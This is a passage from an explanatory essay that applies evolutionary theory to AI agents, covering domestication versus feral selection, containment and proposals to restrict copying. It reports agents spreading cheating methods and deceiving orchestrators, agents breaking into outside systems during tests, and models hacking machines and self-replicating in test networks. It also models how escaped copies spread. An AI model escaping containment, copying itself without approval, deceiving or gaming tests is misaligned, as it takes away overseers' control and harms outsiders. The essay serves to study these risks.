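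Unlike the original Price equation, the paper's extended version also isn't true of every population. For example, a company might have a single team of one person and one AI agent. The person has a performance of 1 and leaves one successor, while the AI agent has a performance of 2 and leaves three copies. Average performance rises from 1.5 to 1.75. Yet every term in Harré's equation is zero, because with only one team and one member of each kind, nothing varies within a kind or between teams. The equation leaves out the change in the proportion of people to AI agents, which could be one of the largest changes in a company that adopts AI.

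The paper's four case studies concern trading firms, a scheduling system at Amazon, the body that manages internet domain names, and lobster fishing in Maine. Harré uses them to illustrate Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, and the last two aren't about AI agents. Harré reports that Amazon's scheduling algorithm gave workers shifts less than eight hours apart, and that the company eventually abandoned the system after workers protested. Harré counts this as selection against bad rules, but it could equally be managers responding to a complaint.

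None of the cases provides an estimate of any term in the equation, and Harré lists as an open question how to measure the terms that link people and AI. To test the theory, a researcher would need to record the rules that many companies use, count how often other companies copy each set, and separately measure the effects on outsiders.

### Could humans and AI become one unit?

So far, people and AI agents have been separate individuals within a group. Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that they could become a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, calls the idea "still speculative" but lists early signs, including people's growing dependence on AI and its influence on whom they meet and what jobs they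 get. Müller and colleagues have also warned of a major evolutionary transition involving AI.

Dependence alone isn't enough. For selection to act on a person and an AI system as a unit, such pairs must themselves meet Lewontin's three conditions, so they need to leave offspring pairs that resemble them. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers three routes:

| Route | What happens | Does the pair reproduce? |
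|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems | AI doesn't reproduce, but changes which people do well | No |
| Evolving AI lineages | AI reproduces by itself and forms stable partnerships with people | Possibly, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
| Inherited AI | Each child receives an AI system copied from its parents' | Yes |

Rainey places today's large language models broadly on the first route. The third route requires only a rule that parents pass on their AI systems, not a change to human biology. Parents already hand down phones with their apps and data, but no society requires it, and most of what a child's chatbot can do comes from a model that millions of strangers also use. Pairs of people and AI systems vary, but their heredity is weak, and there is no evidence that inherited differences between them affect how many children people have. Human generations also last decades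 and developers replace models within months, so a child would have little use for its parents' model by the time it grew up.

Companies could meet the conditions much sooner. They differ and compete but, as Rainey points out, don't ordinarily reproduce. That could change if AI systems stored a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, and others could copy those systems into a new setting with new staff. Markets would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most faithful successors. Rainey expects that such companies would select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI system's routines.

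People already copy prompts, skill files and agent frameworks between companies in large numbers, but this is only part of what reproducing a company would involve. To test whether companies have begun to reproduce, a researcher could check whether new companies resemble the ones whose agents they copied more than others in the same business, and whether the inherited features affect how often the new companies are copied in turn.

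If such units did form, people might not control them. The microbe that became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its energy, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position, because selection on the combined unit does not depend on which part created the other. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability benefited the cell as a whole, and a similarly stable company could still treat its staff as replaceable parts.

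*When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) stresses that Rainey's paper only sets out how a merger could be recognised and doesn't predict one. Rainey's earlier paper is more confident and calls transitions involving people and AI devices "imminently realizable". It also warns that a state or a religious group could decide what the devices pass on. Whoever wrote the rules for inheriting AI systems would have power over families similar to that of the researchers in the bacterial experiment, who chose which communities would reproduce.

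## Human control over which agents are copied

An animal's body usually keeps cheating cells from taking over by restricting which cells can leave descendants, even though no breeder chooses among them. AI developers can similarly restrict which agents are copied. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether people's control over copying makes AI development more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild.

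### How bodies restrict copying

Most animals begin life as a single cell. Suppose that 1% of a parent's cells are cheaters. If each offspring grew from 100 of the parent's cells, chosen at random, 63% of the offspring would contain at least one cheater, which could then multiply at its neighbours' expense. If each offspring grows from one cell, 99% contain no cheaters. The other 1% consist entirely of cheaters, which have no cooperating cells to exploit and will probably fail to build a working body. This bottleneck removes cheaters once a generation and resets the relatedness between an offspring's cells to 1.

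Many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will become eggs and sperm, early in development. A mutation in a liver cell may start a tumour, but the animal's offspring can't inherit it. Plants form their eggs and pollen from growing shoots, so a mutation in a branch can end up in the seeds.

Other controls limit growth within the body. Most cells divide only when they receive chemical signals from other cells, and human cells grown in a dish typically stop for good after roughly 50 divisions. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains more generally that when parts can no longer reproduce independently, they differ less in fitness, and selection can act on the whole instead.

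### The same controls for agents

A developer that runs a model on its own servers copies every instance from one master file. This file is something like a germ line, because nothing an instance does alters it. The isolation is incomplete, because developers also train new models on data from deployed ones, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up ratings to train the GPT-4o update.

Resetting an agent's memory works more like a bottleneck, since each session starts from the same files. In Vaid's experiments, starting a fresh agent largely prevented cheating from carrying over to new tasks. But a reset removes only what agents can't save, and the messages Papadopoulos and colleagues studied could survive in saved files.

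An agent that needs approval before launching others is like a cell that needs a signal before it divides. People can't examine every launch in a large system. If agents start 1,000 helpers a day and a person spends a minute on each, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours. A company can approve a limit instead. If each agent may launch three helpers, and the chain stops after four generations, one agent can have at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 descendants. Something outside the agents has to keep the count, because agents could reset their own, just as most cancers switch on an enzyme that resets a cell's count of its divisions.

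Starting each organism from a single cell purges cheaters only because parents have many offspring and the offspring without cheaters do better. A company that restarts all its agents from one file copies any flaw in that file to every agent. To purge flaws, the company would have to start different teams from different files and compare the teams.

### The argument that AI is bred

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, accepts that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions but argues that this tells us little about what they will become. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had proposed that populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. By this standard, AI development differs from typical natural selection in most of them:

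| | Typical natural selection | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation | Largely designers' deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals |
| What decides which variants are copied | The environment, without foresight | People with some foresight |

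Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Similarly, selection among AI agents is breeding when people decide which agents are copied, and feral selection when agents are copied without a human decision.

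Breeding can produce the opposite of selfishness. Many dog breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. They say he relies on Lewontin's broad definition, which includes breeding, to show that AI is under selection, but that his prediction of selfish AI holds only for blind selection.

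They also deny that competition between companies amounts to blind selection. Airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

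This is a good reply to the idea that competition alone makes AI hungry for power, but it is less reassuring about defectors in general. Air crashes are public, so passengers can avoid an unsafe airline, but a buyer may have no way to notice that an agent quietly harms other people. Breeders have also caused harm unintentionally, and *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned out poisonous. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled all copying in their simulated markets, and one market still filled up with agents that were usually wrong.

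Inheriting traits from many sources makes AI less Darwinian in this framework but no safer, because ways of cheating can also spread between unrelated agents. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

### The argument that control is weakening

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. In the abstract of their April 2026 *PNAS* paper, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

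The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and nobody specified which ones should do well. Parasites appeared that skipped expensive steps in copying and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Some hosts became resistant, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Cooperators also appeared, followed by cheats that invaded them. Defectors can therefore evolve without intelligence or intent. But Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start, so the experiment isn't evidence about whether AI agents will be free to do the same.

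Müller and colleagues argue that anyone can copy and alter openly released weights, and that selection continues after a developer releases a model. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to attack.

They also see some research moving towards an ecosystem, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and an archive keeps the useful versions. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. That makes the process breeding, though agents could still succeed by exploiting flaws in the tests.

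### Many breeders

Boudry accepts that many people now select AI systems but denies that this makes selection blind. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and the older dog breeds, and they bred in different directions because they wanted different things. Having many different selectors should therefore make it less likely that AI systems everywhere become selfish in the same way. If someone breeds a model to keep people hooked, Boudry blames that person's wish for profit, as with cigarettes.

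In the Lande–Arnold relation, a population responds to the average of the selection gradients (β) that its selectors apply, so opposing preferences cancel out but shared ones still affect the population. Dog owners wanted different sizes and coats, but nearly all wanted a dog that didn't bite its owner. People who choose AI agents also have different tastes, but most want low cost and quick results, and few have much reason to reject an agent because it harms strangers.

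Agents also select what gets copied. They choose skill files by their descriptions and copy methods from one another's notes and messages. Google DeepMind controlled which models ran in its swarm, so people did the selecting at that level, but cheating spread among the agents without any human decision.

Humans can control how an agent is copied through one channel but not through another. Boudry is right that developers control the copying of weights on their own servers. Müller and colleagues' description fits shared memory and messages better, and a cheating method can spread through these even if no model can copy its own weights.

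### Whether intelligence weakens control

Farmers bred animals for traits that didn't help them escape, such as higher milk yield in cows. AI developers mostly select for cognitive ability, which people also rely on to keep control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news report from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes this contrast, which Müller and colleagues consider a major weakness of the comparison with domestication. They add that an organism needn't be intelligent to manipulate a more intelligent one. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

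Boudry replies with the example of chess computers, which people have improved for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they have not become harder to control. Boudry argues that a drive for dominance comes only from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Unlike a chess program, which can only choose moves, agents in 2026 can act on computer networks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and on 30 July disclosed three containment failures, according to SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026). Its models had compromised systems belonging to three outside organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test setup had left access open.

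The agents in these incidents don't seem to have been trying to reproduce. OpenAI's were mainly trying to find out how a test was scored, and Anthropic's had been told that they were in an exercise. The incidents therefore aren't examples of feral selection and don't refute Boudry's claim about dominance, but they support the worry that more capable agents can do more damage when a barrier fails, whatever they are trying to do. In April, the neurologist Steven Novella had asked in The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) whether sandboxes, isolated environments for running untrusted programs, would be enough. Novella was thinking of a system that tricks its users into releasing it, but Anthropic's sandbox failed because it was misconfigured.

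### Selecting on behaviour alone

Boudry argued for domestication in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), and a shorter version appeared in *PNAS* in July. Müller and colleagues replied in *PNAS* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour without understanding what produces it. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

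In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

Developers can copy an agent much faster than a breeder can breed dogs, so a mistake in choosing which agent to copy can spread further before anyone notices it. Suppose an agent fails badly in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the developer then deploys enough copies to do a million tasks a day, the copies will fail badly about ten times daily.

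Müller and colleagues also warn that deception gives an AI system leverage over people and could help it gain the ability to copy itself. Boudry objects that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in which deception makes sense. Developers who notice deception retrain the model, so deceiving should reduce a model's chances of being kept. To show that deception had evolved, someone would have to observe deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations.

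How widely a deployed model spreads can depend on how well it deceives people, although Boudry claims otherwise. Buyers choose agents partly on impressions, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment several orchestrators gave more work to a coding agent that cheated than to an honest version. A false impression can lead to more copies whether or not the model has any interest in being copied.

### Whether people could contain feral agents

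The two sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous and that attempts to remove it would favour copies that are harder to remove. They disagree about the outcome. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control selects for escape, and that an efficient self-copying system would eventually take resources people need to survive. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. New viruses sometimes get ahead, but for decades defenders have caught up without a true catastrophe. Parasites also rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

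Control needn't be perfect to stop a feral population. Suppose each escaped copy makes an average of *R* new copies before someone removes it. As in the contagion model, the line dies out if *R* is below 1. An escape then produces an average of 1/(1 − *R*) copies, including the first. That is 2 copies if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9.

Each copy may also be a variant that defenders can't remove fast enough. If one copy in 1,000 is such a variant, about one escape in 500 will produce one when *R* is 0.5, and about one in 100 when *R* is 0.9. Stronger control therefore reduces the risk even when weaker control would already make most lines die out.

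The number of unauthorised copies also depends on how often agents escape. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that these copies can accumulate without limit as the authorised population grows, even if every escaped line eventually dies out. For example, suppose a company runs a million agents and one in 10,000 produces an escaped copy each round. With *R* at 0.5, there will be about 200 escaped copies at any time. If the company expands to ten million agents with the same safeguards, there will be about 2,000.

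The history of computer viruses supports Boudry only in part. *The Selfish Machine* classes most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they spread without mutating. A programmer has to write the next version, which gives defenders time. An AI system that could adapt by itself would give them less time, although defenders would have their own AI systems. Boudry expects people to use obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

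### What models can do without help

A feral population would need models that can copy themselves, keep the copies running and pass on differences that affect how well later copies spread. Evidence on copying has changed quickly, but there is little evidence on the other two abilities.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks related to self-replication and concluded that none posed a credible threat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 types of task, but on only 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

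The strongest laboratory result since then came in May 2026, when *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that models had broken into other computers in a test network and set up working copies of themselves there. Müller and colleagues cite it in their reply as a sign that the threat is near. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who directs an AI safety group in Berkeley, warning that it may soon be impossible to shut down a rogue AI. It also quotes security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares many test targets to "soft jelly" and thinks the results might look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

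In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that a model might be able to replicate itself without a data centre. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Small models could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate. Copies spread over many cheap devices would be hard to shut down because there would be no central place to do it, though their number might take days to double. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps.

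These results go further than *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October. It rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting, but that judgement rests on two studies from 2025, one with weak evidence for autonomous replication and one with weak evidence against it. The review also points out that neither study showed a model continuing to replicate without human help while acquiring resources and avoiding detection, and the later tests don't show that either.

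Models can therefore copy themselves under favourable conditions, but nobody has demonstrated a population that maintains itself against real defences. Evolution would also require inherited differences among the copies. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues wrote in their April paper that known agents couldn't fully replicate themselves and that people still maintained them. In their July reply, they describe self-replication as already achieved. These statements are compatible if the first refers to the whole cycle, including maintenance, and the second only to making a copy.

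Slow growth would help defenders only if they noticed it. Axios reports that the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and that the two affected organisations Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything. If the number of copies of an agent doubled every five days and nobody noticed for 90 days, one copy could become about 260,000, provided the agent found enough machines.

### How certain people need to be before acting

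Müller and colleagues think regulators should act before a feral population appears. They cite the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also compare the present with the years before COVID-19. In their view, scientists already knew every conceivable route by which new animal diseases could reach people, and stricter rules could have limited those routes.

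Boudry objects that the precautionary principle ignores the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more fossil fuel, and the resulting air pollution killed many people. Boudry also doubts that anyone had foreseen all the routes to a pandemic, since many epidemiologists expected the next one to come from influenza.

This disagreement has little bearing on the most dangerous case. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and such a ban would do little harm because few legitimate uses need an agent that nobody can stop. The principle matters more for restrictions on openly released weights, which have many useful applications. If Boudry is right that people can't predict which feral agents would cause trouble, that favours rules about copying in general over a list of forbidden behaviours.

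### Proposals to restrict copying

Müller and colleagues propose to restrict replication, track variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception gives agents no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They would require human approval before an agent deploys or hosts itself, a review of modified and merged models, and routine tests for deception. They also recommend licensing, audits and releasing models in stages.

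Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They would assess a whole system of agents for five properties: whether it can create new instances, whether prompts, memories or code pass to later versions, whether that inherited material changes, whether some variants do better than others, and whether agents can reach the outside world. High-impact systems would have to keep records of ancestry and use signed, revocable agents, and they would be banned from deploying themselves unsupervised.

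Each of these controls would stop something different, and openly released weights limit all of them:

| Control | What it would stop | Who could enforce it | How open weights limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before agents launch or host copies | Agents multiplying without a human decision | Developers and cloud companies | Users can run a model without the approval step |
| Records of ancestry | Known flaws surviving unnoticed in descendants | Developers, model repositories and auditors | Nobody has to record a private copy |
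| Signed, revocable agents | Known bad variants continuing to use services | Companies that host or deal with agents | Unsigned copies still run on their owners' machines |
| Tests for deception | Developers and buyers copying deceptive agents | Developers, regulators and large customers | Later users can select for deception again |

Requiring approval to launch new agents would not have prevented the outbreak of cheating in the DeepMind swarm, because the agents spread the method without launching any. Records of ancestry might have helped afterwards. If each note and library entry had listed its sources, the researchers could have traced the false proofs to the first one and deleted everything based on it. Agents sometimes reword what they copy, so the system would have to record what each agent had read as well as what it wrote.

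Counting how many of the five properties a system has could mislead regulators. The DeepMind agents had persistent notes, new variations on a trick and a reward for using it, but they didn't create other agents. A rule that applied only to systems with all five properties would have missed them. Regulators might do better to check each copying channel for heredity, variation and selection, and to treat self-deployment and outside access as reasons for stricter control.

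Records of models' ancestry have limits even where people support them. Laufer and colleagues found that some developers already violate the licences of the models they modify, and these developers may leave out a model's ancestry too. Repositories could refuse models without a record, but users could still exchange those models elsewhere.

People can change selection pressures without controlling every copy. A government or large company can refuse to buy agents that fail tests for deception, and courts can make companies pay for harm their agents cause to outsiders. But using the same tests repeatedly selects for agents that hide their cheating, so this approach needs varied checks and some way to discover harm after deployment.

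Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can reliably recall them. Enforcement then depends on whoever controls the machines that run the model. Cloud companies can shut down accounts and check customers' identities, and identity checks stopped many models in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. These protections would weaken if small models learned to spread across cheap devices, as Zhou and Freeman expect. Device makers and network operators would then have to do more of the policing, even though they gain little from it.

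The surest time to restrict copying is before a model's weights are released, but withholding all weights would prevent researchers such as El and Zou from running experiments in which they train models themselves. A narrower rule would withhold only the weights of models that can copy themselves in realistic tests. It would need a safety margin, because a model that fails those tests at release might pass them after other developers train it further.
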